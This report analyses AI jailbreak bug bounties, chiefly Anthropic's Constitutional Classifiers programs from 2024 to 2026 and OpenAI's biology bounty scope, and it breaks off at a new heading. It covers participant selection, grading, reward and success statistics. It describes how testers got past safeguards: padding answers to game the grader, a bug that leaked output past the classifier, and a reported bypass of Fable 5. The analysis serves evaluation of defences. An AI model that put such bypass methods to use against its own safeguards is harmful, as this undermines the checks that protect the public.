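OpenAI's continuing bounty was meant for its frontier models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward". But in late October, OpenAI still listed GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope after July 27, even though the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17.

That notice may be out of date. OpenAI said it would tell participants about future scope changes, so they may already be testing GPT-6 models without a public announcement. In that case, people deciding whether to apply can't tell which model they would be testing. If the notice is current, OpenAI is paying up to $50,000 for jailbreaks of a model it has since replaced, and its newest models have no biology bounty.

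## Anthropic's 2024 jailbreak bounty on HackerOne

Anthropic offered outsiders money for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard eleven months before OpenAI opened its first biology bounty. Both companies used an application form and a list of ten dangerous questions. OpenAI has released almost no figures about its program, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports how many people applied to Anthropic's, how the company chose among them and how far the participants got. Nearly all of the researchers who wrote the paper worked at Anthropic, so it is largely the company's account of its own program.

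### The August 2024 call

According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company already had an invite-only program on HackerOne that rewarded researchers for finding safety problems in its public models. On August 8, 2024, Anthropic extended the program to its next generation of safeguards. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area, such as cybersecurity or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

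Payments to independent researchers for finding safety flaws in a chatbot's answers were rare. Axios wrote that no technology company had a formal process for making them, but that overlooks Anthropic's earlier program. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, told Axios that many developers' bounties excluded jailbreaks, as OpenAI's did. He also said there was broad recognition that all deployed models could be jailbroken to some extent. If so, a developer learns little from another jailbreak of a public model and more from testing whether anyone can defeat a new safeguard across a whole list of questions.

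Anthropic encouraged applications from experienced AI security researchers and from people who had shown they could find jailbreaks in language models. Applications were open for eight days, until August 16, and Anthropic planned to contact successful applicants in the fall. It kept the first phase invite-only so it could refine its processes and respond to reports quickly, and it hoped to open the program more widely later. Everyone else could still report safety problems in its current models by email, but Anthropic didn't mention a reward for that.

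HackerOne also publicized the call in *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which consists of a short introduction followed by Anthropic's text and adds no conditions for applicants. By November 2024, Anthropic listed two private bounties on the platform, one for model safety and one for security vulnerabilities. In July 2026, it still had HackerOne bounties for its classifiers and for security vulnerabilities.

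### An unreleased safeguard on a public model

Participants got early access to a safeguard, but not to a new model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the research, identifies the model as the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which anyone could already use. (Claude is Anthropic's family of models.)

The new part was a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of safeguards. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing allowed and forbidden kinds of content and had a language model generate many examples of each.

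The model was public, so participants couldn't use the program to get dangerous knowledge that was otherwise out of reach. Forbidden answers would have been easier to get from the ordinary product, which didn't have the new classifiers. Participants did get a description of a defense that Anthropic hoped to use on later models, and practice against it. A dishonest participant could have found a weakness and kept it secret to use on a future product.

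The prototype was also far too strict to release. Sharma and colleagues report that it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They deliberately favored robustness over convenience, but this makes the results harder to apply to a real product, because a classifier that blocks more requests is harder to jailbreak but less useful.

Anthropic thanks the security companies Haize Labs and Gray Swan, and the UK AI Safety Institute, for attacking other versions of the prototype outside the bounty. SecureBio does similar work for OpenAI.

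### From 800 applications to 85 reports

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including six who did not come through the application process. If each application came from a different person, the company accepted 399 of 800 applicants.

| Stage | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 800 | |
| People invited after applying | 399 | 50% of applications |
| All people invited | 405 | Includes 6 from other routes |
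| Active participants (estimate) | 183 | 45% of people invited |
| Reports received | 113 | 0.62 per active participant |
| Reports kept for analysis | 85 | 75% of reports received |

An acceptance rate of 50% is high for a private program. Anthropic says it took the highest scorers, but when half of the applicants get in, that means little more than scoring above the median. Sharma and colleagues don't explain how the six others got in. Anthropic may have invited them by name.

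Fewer than half of the people invited became active. Some had probably lost interest or run out of free time, since they applied in August and didn't hear back until the fall. Anthropic got about one active participant for every four applications.

Sharma and colleagues counted people as active if they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers. The second condition may have been meant to exclude people who weren't really attacking the system, but it was a weak test because the prototype was so strict. If the classifiers blocked 44% of ordinary messages independently of one another, about 99% of people who sent 15 ordinary messages would have had at least three blocked. The 183 people counted as active may therefore include some who were mostly using Claude for other things.

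It is also unclear how many of the 183 active participants found something worth reporting. One person could send several reports, so the 113 reports may have come from fewer than 113 people (62% of active participants), and most participants may have reported nothing.

Triage removed 17 of the reports as not applicable. The researchers then dropped nine that were on the wrong subject and two that participants had replaced with new versions, which left 85. The August call had mentioned cybersecurity, while all ten questions in the program were about CBRN weapons. That might explain a few of the nine off-topic reports, but participants also received detailed instructions, which presumably made the subject clear.

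### How Claude scored the applicants

The application form included questions about applicants' experience with jailbreaking, as well as open-ended questions. Anthropic had its Claude 3 Opus model score the written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, then admitted the applicants with the highest scores.

Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma and colleagues list the criteria as available time, red-teaming experience and demonstrated ethical judgment, which overlap with the three scores but don't match them exactly. For example, it's unclear whether an applicant who wrote a careful application but had only two hours a week to spare would have scored higher for effort than one who had every evening free but wrote a few lines.

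Sharma and colleagues published the distribution of scores for the people invited, but not the questions, the instructions to Claude, the cutoff or how Anthropic combined the scores. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a 5 for skill could make up for a 2 for ethics, which matters a great deal if the ethics score was supposed to keep dangerous people out.

Applicants also chose one of three labels for their experience: new to jailbreaking, part-timer or hobbyist, or full-time bug bounty hunter. Most of those accepted had some experience. Anthropic's call had asked for experienced researchers or people with demonstrated expertise, but the group also included "motivated newcomers".

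One advantage of this method is that it lets in newcomers. HackerOne's usual invitation process would pass over a chemist or linguist who had a talent for jailbreaks but no record on the platform. Written answers let Anthropic consider such people, and with Claude it could do so with little staff time. At five minutes per application, a staff member would have needed about 67 hours to read and score 800 of them.

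### Whether the scores show that people can be trusted

Claude could only judge what applicants wrote. This is a reasonable way to start assessing skill, because someone who has found jailbreaks can usually describe the work in a way that a beginner can't. A follow-up test could also check whether applicants have the skill they claim.

An ethics score is much weaker evidence. Someone who plans to misuse the program knows that the right answer is to report flaws privately and avoid causing harm, and can write this as easily as anyone else. The score might exclude people who are careless or who openly say they'd sell a jailbreak, but it can do little to exclude a competent liar. If 1% of applicants meant harm but wrote as convincingly as the rest, about 1% of the people Anthropic invited would also have meant harm, however strict the cutoff.

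Using a language model to score applicants creates another problem, because people who know how to manipulate a model's answers may also know how to get high marks from one. The August call didn't tell applicants that a model would score them, though people applying to an AI company may have guessed.

Sharma and colleagues published no validation of the scores. They don't compare Claude's scores with a person's or report whether participants with higher skill scores got more of the forbidden questions answered. The distribution they published confirms only that Anthropic invited people with high scores.

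Some of this would have been easy to check. Anthropic could have asked two employees to score 100 applications without seeing Claude's scores, then measured how often all three agreed. It could also have admitted a few low-scoring applicants at random and compared their results with everyone else's. Testing the ethics score would be harder, since serious misconduct is probably rare and people who commit it try to hide it.

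Anthropic chose participants partly by how much effort Claude judged they had put into the application form, yet 55% of those chosen never became active. A high effort score therefore didn't guarantee effort later. The score may still have been useful, because the people Anthropic rejected might have done even less.

Anthropic's later handling of its bounties also suggests that it didn't consider selecting participants sufficient. For later rounds, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, counted queries only from people whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude anyone who might be using the program "for purposes other than red-teaming". During those rounds, Anthropic also replaced general credits for its models with access to the test system only, partly to prevent misuse. These sensible precautions rely on what participants do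 rather than what they write about themselves.

A weak test of character was probably good enough for the 2024 program, because the model was public and the researchers had chosen questions that didn't contain hazardous information. Admitting the wrong person therefore couldn't do much damage. The same test would be far less adequate for a restricted model with its safeguards removed. But a place in the 2024 program had some lasting value, since Anthropic began its next private round in May 2025 with the same participants, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

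### What Anthropic and HackerOne each did

Anthropic published the application form, set the criteria, ran Claude on the answers and decided whom to admit. Sharma and colleagues mention no role for HackerOne's matching algorithm, reputation scores or background checks. HackerOne may have applied its usual account requirements, but nothing suggests that it chose the participants.

HackerOne hosted the program and received the reports, which its triage staff graded. The staff used Anthropic's model and method to decide whether an answer counted, but they had more discretion over whether a report was applicable.

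Anthropic's employees were also involved after triage. According to the paper, Clare O'Hara and Scott Goodfriend reviewed bounty reports and supported the program. Goodfriend and Jesse Mu set up participants' access to the guarded model, and Euan Ong led the analysis of the results.

Anthropic used its own models at every stage. Claude 3 Opus scored applicants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the target and the starting point for the classifiers, and Claude graded the reports. This made the program quick and consistent, but any mistake its models tend to make could have affected several stages at once, and no outside party checked the scores or grades.

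### How Claude graded the reports

To learn what a harmful answer would look like, the researchers first put the forbidden questions to models trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse harmful requests. A language model then compiled a grading rubric for each question, listing the key information the answers had in common.

For the cooking chatbot from earlier, the checklist for a secret cake recipe might have 12 items, such as the oven temperature and the type of flour. If a version of the chatbot with no restrictions covers ten of them on average, a jailbroken answer has to cover at least five to count as a success.

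HackerOne's triage staff had Claude compare each submitted answer with the checklist. Participants then learned which answers had passed, but not their exact scores. For most of the program, they could revise a report once after getting this feedback.

The bounty was easier than a real attack in one respect, because a grader told participants whether the chatbot's answers were correct and complete. An attacker with no training in chemistry can't easily judge that.

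The graders also had to check that participants hadn't made up the answers. Participants submitted the ID numbers of their messages to Claude, and if at least two of their answers passed, the team retrieved the original exchange and graded it again. This is an advantage of testing on the developer's own system, because the developer has a record of what the model actually wrote.

However, participants discovered a serious weakness in the method. An answer could cover many checklist items with a lot of related but harmless science and no usable instructions. Sharma and colleagues reviewed high-scoring reports by hand, found many like this, and concluded that participants had mainly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers.

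This conclusion is plausible, because participants were paid for answers that passed and had no reason to make them more dangerous than necessary. But the people who built the classifiers drew it, and they published only a couple of examples for readers to judge.

### Rewards and hours of work

Anthropic paid up to $15,000 for each report, depending on how many of the ten questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. It spent $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for a survey. No reported jailbreak got past the classifiers on all ten questions, so probably nobody earned the full $15,000.

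Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on the program, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's publicity uses the lower end of this range, "over 3,000 hours".

The estimate came from the usage logs. The researchers divided time into equal blocks and counted a person as working during any block in which that person sent at least one query. With 15-minute blocks, for example, someone who sent queries at 10:02, 10:05 and 10:40 would be counted as working for two blocks, or 30 minutes.

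The estimated total depends heavily on the block length. Partway through the program, the researchers asked participants how many hours they had worked and paid $50 per response, regardless of the answer. They received 69 responses and chose the block length that made the estimate from the logs match the reported hours.

They estimated the uncertainty of the result by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the 69 responses to see how much the estimate changes. They also tested the method by splitting the responses 1,000 times into a group of 45, used to set the length of the blocks, and a group of 24, used to check the prediction.

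These tests showed that an ordinary bootstrap interval would have been much too narrow. To include the correct total 90% of the time, the researchers had to use a range covering about 99.9% of the bootstrap results, which is why the published interval is so wide.

The survey may still have pushed the estimate up, because everything was calibrated to people's own reports, and people often overestimate how long they have worked. Automated queries could also have inflated the total, but when the researchers excluded queries that arrived too fast for a person to have typed, the estimate changed by less than 150 hours, or about 3%.

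If the 183 active participants did all of the work, they averaged about 26 hours each, or three hours a week over the two months of testing. Excluding survey payments, Anthropic paid about $92,000, or around $20 an hour using the central estimate of hours worked. Participants didn't share this money evenly, and those who found nothing earned nothing for their reports.

### The result at two thresholds

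No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. Nine reports answered more than six.

The researchers also applied a stricter threshold, which required about as much detail as the unrestricted model would give. No single report answered more than five questions at that level, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

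Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on the definition. Sharma and colleagues define one as a method that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a subject and produces highly detailed answers. By that definition, nobody succeeded. In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues use "high-risk vulnerability" for an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight questions at the half-detail level. The jailbreaks in the nine best reports from 2024 got answers to at least seven of ten questions, a similar share.

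Results at the stricter threshold also make the classifiers look somewhat more robust than they were. Participants needed only half the detail to get paid and received feedback only on whether they had reached that level, so they had good reason to move on once an answer passed. The stricter results therefore come from people who weren't aiming for that threshold, and Sharma and colleagues accept that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. In later rounds, Anthropic added a bonus for more detailed answers.

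The results also depended on which questions Anthropic chose. At the half-detail level, participants answered the easiest question in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four. A participant might well have answered all ten questions if they had all been as easy as the easiest one, and the classifiers would have looked almost perfect if they had all been as hard as the hardest.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The team found that the classifier had caught the harmful content, but a programming error let participants see up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after that point. The researchers didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers, but it was a failure of the system as a whole, which is what matters against a real attacker. Bug bounties are good at finding ordinary software flaws like this one.

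The team later took a random 10% sample of the queries from the program and tried them on several versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16%, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the classifier that checks inputs lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because participants had often strayed from the original questions to avoid triggering the classifiers, but the comparison suggests that the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers.

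By then, Anthropic had an improved version that would have refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, compared with 44% for the older prototype. It also blocked even more of the sampled queries, but participants had written those queries to beat the prototype and had no chance to adapt to the new version.

### From red-teaming results to real risk

Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate what their results would mean for a long and dangerous scientific project. Their best participant had got full answers to six of ten questions, so they assumed that an attacker would get a full answer for 60% of the steps and a partial answer for the rest. They also assumed that the chance of completing a step was 95% with a full answer and 50% with a partial one.

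On average, the attacker would then complete each step 77% of the time, compared with 95% for someone using a model without safeguards. This difference compounds with each step, so the chance of completing all the steps in a 50-step project drops from about 8% to about one in 470,000, a reduction of about 36,000 times. Sharma and colleagues ran simulations and found a median reduction of around 100,000 times.

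They call the model illustrative, and its result depends on the assumption that one failed step ends the whole project. Real projects usually allow people to try again. If people could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the attacker would complete each step about 95% of the time, compared with 99.75% for someone using the unrestricted model. Over 50 steps, the safeguards would then reduce the chance of success by a factor of about 13, which would still be worthwhile but is far less than 100,000.

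### How much the lack of a universal jailbreak proves

The 2024 result is better evidence than OpenAI's silence about its biology bounties, because Anthropic published how many people tried and about how long they spent. None of the roughly 180 people, most of whom had some experience, defeated the prototype on all ten questions in two months.

The 2024 bounty doesn't show that more capable people would have failed. When Anthropic let anyone attack a newer version of the system in February 2025, one team found a universal jailbreak within a week. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in a later bounty found no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question. Experts working outside that bounty did find universal jailbreaks of the same system, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

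The difference could be due to skill, time or tools, and Cunningham and colleagues don't separate them. Pay may also have contributed. Experts who can earn several hundred dollars an hour as consultants have little reason to join a program that paid an average of about $20, unless they're confident of winning the top prize or enjoy the challenge. Anthropic could choose only from the people who applied.

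## Anthropic's open challenge of 2025 and the private programs that followed

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic ran an online demo that let anyone try to jailbreak its Constitutional Classifiers, with no application or invitation required. The challenge had eight levels. At each level, participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the classifiers, to give a detailed answer to a question about chemical weapons.

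At first Anthropic offered no money. On February 5 it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It published the conditions on HackerOne.

### Four teams passed every level

Anthropic counted 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it, or roughly 885 chats and 11 hours each. The same number of people passed the first level, so Anthropic seems to have counted only those who got at least one forbidden answer. An unknown number of others may have tried and failed.

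Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, then passed them all on the sixth and seventh days. The team, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had what Anthropic considered a universal jailbreak and won the $20,000. Valen Tagliabue was the first to finish and won the $10,000. Hunter Senft-Grupp's method was borderline universal because it needed substantial changes for some questions. Andres Aldana also passed all eight levels, but without a universal jailbreak.

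Under the announced rules, Senft-Grupp and Aldana would have received nothing. Anthropic paid them anyway, which brought the total to $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same total and breakdown of results.

Four participants got past the classifiers on every question, but Anthropic counted only one as having found a universal jailbreak. Its judgment therefore affected both the payments and the headline result.

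An automated grader based on Claude checked the answers during the challenge. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most people ran the grader again. Anthropic later found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run, and it regraded the work of two people who had passed level seven but not level eight.

Anyone could take part in this challenge without approval. Anthropic wanted to test its safeguard classifiers before adding them to its products, so it gave all participants early access at the same time.

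### Why the 2024 and 2025 results don't compare

The two programs differed in almost every way that could affect the result, so it doesn't follow that an open crowd did in a week what Anthropic's chosen participants couldn't do in two months.

| | Private program, 2024 | Open challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | 405 people invited by Anthropic | Anyone |
| People counted | 183 | 339 |
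| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on CBRN weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Classifiers | Prototype that blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic | Later version, tuned to block far less |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The classifiers are probably the most important difference. In Anthropic's tests, the updated version increased refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points, which gave attackers much more opportunity.

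The 2025 participants also had fewer questions to get through, all in one field, and got faster feedback because they could consult the grader as they went instead of revising a report once. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the demo. On a real product, it could investigate people who kept triggering the classifiers and update the classifiers in response.

Even without these differences, one universal jailbreak would be weak evidence that the open crowd was better at finding them. The two groups worked about 8,420 hours in total, 44% of them in the open challenge. If both groups were equally likely to find a universal jailbreak in any given hour, a single success would have come from the open challenge 44% of the time.

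A fair comparison would have needed both groups to attack the same classifiers, with the same questions and feedback. The groups may also have overlapped, with some of the 2024 participants joining the open challenge.

### A return to invitations in May 2025

Anthropic's next program was private again. It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak that worked across many CBRN topics (Anthropic, 2025). Participants tested an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As in 2024, they got access to the safeguard before its release, but the model was already public.

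Anthropic started with researchers from the 2024 program and invited applications from experienced red-teamers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. It said it kept the program invite-only so it could give timely feedback.

The application forms that Claude scored in 2024 therefore helped people get into a second program with a higher top reward. The announcement doesn't say these people had to have found anything in the first program. It also doesn't mention the February winners, whose results were better evidence of skill than any application form, though they could presumably apply like everyone else.

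The program ended on May 18. On May 22, the day it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic moved the participants to a new private bounty for that model's classifiers and said they might test other safety systems later. Anthropic was still accepting applications. It therefore had a standing group of testers it could move from one system to the next, more than a year before OpenAI made its biology bounty continuous.

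Anthropic also asked people without an invitation to report universal jailbreaks that were circulating on social media or other public platforms and that revealed information about biological threats. It didn't mention a reward in this request.

The program's results also helped Anthropic decide what it could safely release. Claude Opus 4 came with protections for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers severe risks. Anthropic's report on those protections includes the bug bounty's red-teaming in its analysis of whether the safeguards worked, so that part of the analysis depended on the skill of the testers Anthropic chose.

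Besides running the bounty, Anthropic had the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. These government bodies had early access to the models as well as the safeguards.

### Results for four versions of the classifiers

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results from red-teaming four classifier systems. Participants had to get answers to eight CBRN questions, and the top reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. The high-risk findings in the table are attacks that got half-detailed answers to at least six questions.

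| System | Model it guarded | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier: checks the output together with the input | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade: a cheap classifier sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 |
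| Production grade: a check on the model's internal activity comes before the stronger classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 |

The last-generation system had 13 findings in 695,000 queries, a rate of about 0.0187 per thousand queries, or one for about every 53,000. Participants sent 198,000 queries to the production-grade system and had one high-risk finding.

The newer systems achieved this while blocking little ordinary use. The production-grade version refused 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial and used 3.5% as much computing power as the last-generation system. This is a big improvement on the 2024 prototype.

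However, the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the last-generation system's rate, participants would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but one or none about 12% of the time. Combining the three newer systems gives better evidence, with eight findings in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally robust, a gap at least this large in favor of the newer ones would appear only about 4% or 5% of the time. So the newer systems are probably harder to jailbreak than the old one, but the order among the three is uncertain.

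This calculation also assumes that the findings are independent, but one talented participant could have made several of the 13.

Counting queries also has a problem, because people work in different ways. In the production-grade round, participants sent about 114 queries per estimated hour of work. If someone had used a script to send another 50,000 useless queries, the published rate would have fallen from 0.00505 to about 0.00403 even though the classifiers had not improved.

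The time participants needed is a useful second measure, although they reported it themselves. Four jailbreaks of the last-generation system got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail level, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one jailbreak of the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The single high-risk finding against the production-grade system took 30 hours and didn't cover all eight questions.

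Anthropic also changed the rules between the second and third systems, raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing four of the questions, and giving participants the old ones to practice on, along with their grading checklists. It paid more for universal jailbreaks than for attacks that answered fewer questions.

Each additional answer with at least 75% of the detail in an unguarded model's answer also multiplied the reward by 1.05. If these multipliers compound, four such answers would turn a $10,000 reward into about $12,155.

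These changes make comparisons between the earlier and later rounds less reliable. The practice material probably made jailbreaks easier to find, but lower pay for partial success may have discouraged people from reporting an attack that worked on six questions, which was enough to count as high-risk. Some of the new questions may also have been harder or easier than the ones they replaced.

### Access that was worth having for its own sake

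Participants in the earlier rounds could spend the API credits Anthropic gave them on something other than the bounty. Misuse of the credits was one reason Cunningham and colleagues limited participants to the test system for the last two systems in the table.

The new arrangement still gave participants free use of a strong model. The classifiers looked for CBRN content, so a participant could have used the test system to write software or edit essays without triggering them.

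The researchers counted only people with a refusal rate above 5%, which kept most such use out of their statistics. For example, someone who sent 2,000 ordinary requests would expect about one refusal from the production-grade system, but would need more than 100 to be counted.

This works much better with classifiers that rarely block harmless requests than it would have with the 2024 prototype. The rule may leave out an occasional skilled attacker who seldom gets caught, but leaving out queries raises the number of findings per query, so the rule makes the classifiers look slightly worse.

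Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many people misused their access or what they did with it. The precautions show only that Anthropic considered misuse a real possibility. The most likely misuse was probably using Claude for free to do ordinary work, because someone looking for dangerous information would have had little reason to choose a system built to block it.

An invitation could therefore be valuable to someone who never planned to report a jailbreak. Such people have a reason to exaggerate their interest on an application form, and Anthropic could detect the exaggeration only after admitting them.

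### What a failed attack says about the testers

Experts outside the bounty broke the two-stage system after the bounty's participants had failed to break it completely. This limits what a developer can conclude when participants find no jailbreaks. Any successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but finding none shows only that the safeguard held against the people the developer chose, with the skills, tools and time they had.

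Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious weakness, and a program then reports no findings. The same published result should reduce our estimate to about 9% if participants would find such a weakness 90% of the time, but only to about 44% if they would find it 20% of the time.

Anthropic could measure the participants' skill by secretly giving them a system with a known weakness and seeing how many find it. Without such a test, outsiders have to guess how skilled they are.

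### Cybersecurity bounties and Fable 5 in 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic was also using bounties to test its safeguards against cyberattacks. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on June 9, introduced Fable 5, a model for general use with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a restricted version of the same model with some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreaks of the cybersecurity classifiers in over 1,000 hours.

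SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gives more detail from the model's system card about two bounties, one public and one private. In the public bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each working only on a particular, fairly simple task. The private bounty received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks. Anthropic had said in 2024 that it hoped to open its jailbreak bounty more widely.

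The score of two to zero doesn't mean much, because we can't tell which group worked harder. The published figures give attempts for one program and submissions for the other.

The meaning of "universal" had also changed. In the biology bounties, it meant getting past the classifiers on a fixed list of questions. For Fable 5, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt or program that lets a person use the model as if it had no safeguards. This standard is harder for attackers to meet, so a developer can more easily report that nobody met it.

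The estimate of 1,000 hours also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If people find universal jailbreaks at random, an average of once every 330 hours, they still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. The result therefore can't rule out a somewhat lower rate, even for the same participants.

According to SC Media, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single cybersecurity questions within a few hours and had extended it to some multi-step tasks after about two days, but did not complete a long malicious task. The institute warned against using the time and effort this took to compare Fable 5's safeguards with those of other models.

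Anthropic (2026) also describes tests by private firms, mostly on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. Trajectory Labs succeeded at one difficult task and several simpler ones but found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs failed after about 20 hours, and ALICE couldn't get the model to complete any of the assigned tasks. Professional testers don't always succeed, but the institute's rapid progress is another reason not to treat the bounty result as the limit of what attackers can do.

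### The Amazon report and a new way to submit jailbreaks

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its public launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify several software vulnerabilities. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

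According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic then opened another program on HackerOne, where security researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 for Anthropic to review. Participants use the released model, so they don't need early access. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

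Anthropic's two announcements about the program mention no reward, so it may not be a bounty in the usual sense. They also give no closing date, and the program was probably still open in late 2026. The Fable 5 system card separately lists a bug bounty among the protections against biological and chemical misuse.

Anthropic has also been developing a severity scale for these jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the draft Anthropic published, the levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn the method. Anthropic may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

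A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is automatically rated CJS-0. Going by Anthropic's account, the finding in the Amazon report would probably get that rating, even though it led the government to restrict two models. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that treats such findings as minor, but the principle is reasonable, because blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw does little good if a weaker public model can find it too.

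The last part of the score rates how easy a jailbreak is to learn. A jailbreak gets full marks if it is already public and none if a trusted researcher has kept it confidential, which makes sense as a measure of immediate danger. But if Anthropic ever uses this rating to set rewards, researchers who report a jailbreak privately could earn less than those who report one that has already leaked.

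## HackerOne as host of Anthropic's security bounty and as a user of its restricted models

Anthropic also pays for reports of ordinary software flaws through HackerOne. It used to run this bounty privately, alongside an unpaid vulnerability disclosure program for people without an invitation. On May 7, 2026, it opened the bounty to everyone and closed the disclosure program to new reports. In the closing notice, Anthropic (2026) directed researchers to the bounty and promised to keep triaging the reports it already had.

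Two months later, HackerOne announced that it was using Claude Mythos 5, the restricted model Anthropic had introduced in June. The researchers on HackerOne's platform did not get access.

### What the public bounty covers

The bounty covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and made-up answers, and asks people to report those by email. Researchers must supply a working proof of concept. If a report written by AI is false or purely theoretical, Anthropic may close it as "Not Applicable", which lowers the researcher's reputation on HackerOne.

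One of the limits concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which normally asks for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic is working on a general fix for bypasses of this permission prompt and warns that it will probably close new reports of them as duplicates. This makes sense if one fix will resolve many reports. But researchers can't see what the planned fix covers, so anyone who finds a new bypass has to trust Anthropic that the fix would have covered it.

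The only fixed reward in the policy is $100. Anthropic may pay it for a report that leads to a warning in its documentation, or for a flaw that another company fixes with Anthropic's coordination.

Anthropic also separates core products from non-core ones, and it counts a feature in beta or research preview as non-core for the first month. If non-core flaws earn less, as the label suggests, someone who finds a flaw in a week-old feature could gain by waiting three weeks to report it. But another researcher might report it first, and Anthropic pays only for the first report it can reproduce. OpenAI's campaign bonuses for new features instead encourage early reporting.

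Anthropic's rules for flaws that are already public are harder to follow. In one place, it says it will decide case by case if an official patch has been out for less than seven days. In another, it excludes widely publicized flaws until a patch has been out for 30 days. It can make exceptions, but waiting the full 30 days is safer.

### HackerOne accounts for testing

Anyone who creates an account to test Anthropic's products must use a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne username to the requests they send. For example, a researcher with the username "icingfan" would sign up for Claude with the HackerOne address in that name and label their test requests "icingfan".

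Anthropic says this helps it investigate and confirm reports. Its staff can look up what the researcher did and can presumably tell a test from a real attack more easily. The label alone is weak evidence because anyone can type someone else's username. The email address is stronger, since HackerOne issues it.

The old disclosure program had the same rule, but the move to a bounty may have made reporting harder for some people. HackerOne checks identity for bounties but not for disclosure programs, so someone who wants to warn Anthropic about a flaw without seeking payment might now need to show an identity document.

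People may be able to avoid the identity check by using the HackerOne submission form that Anthropic lists on its website as its security contact. The notice closing the disclosure program offers the same form as an alternative to the bounty page. Anthropic doesn't say whether people who use the form have to pass the check.

HackerOne therefore has some control over who can take part, even though the bounty is public. If HackerOne closes a researcher's account, that person can no longer follow Anthropic's testing rules. Anthropic itself sets other limits, such as excluding residents of countries under US sanctions.

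### How HackerOne got Mythos 5

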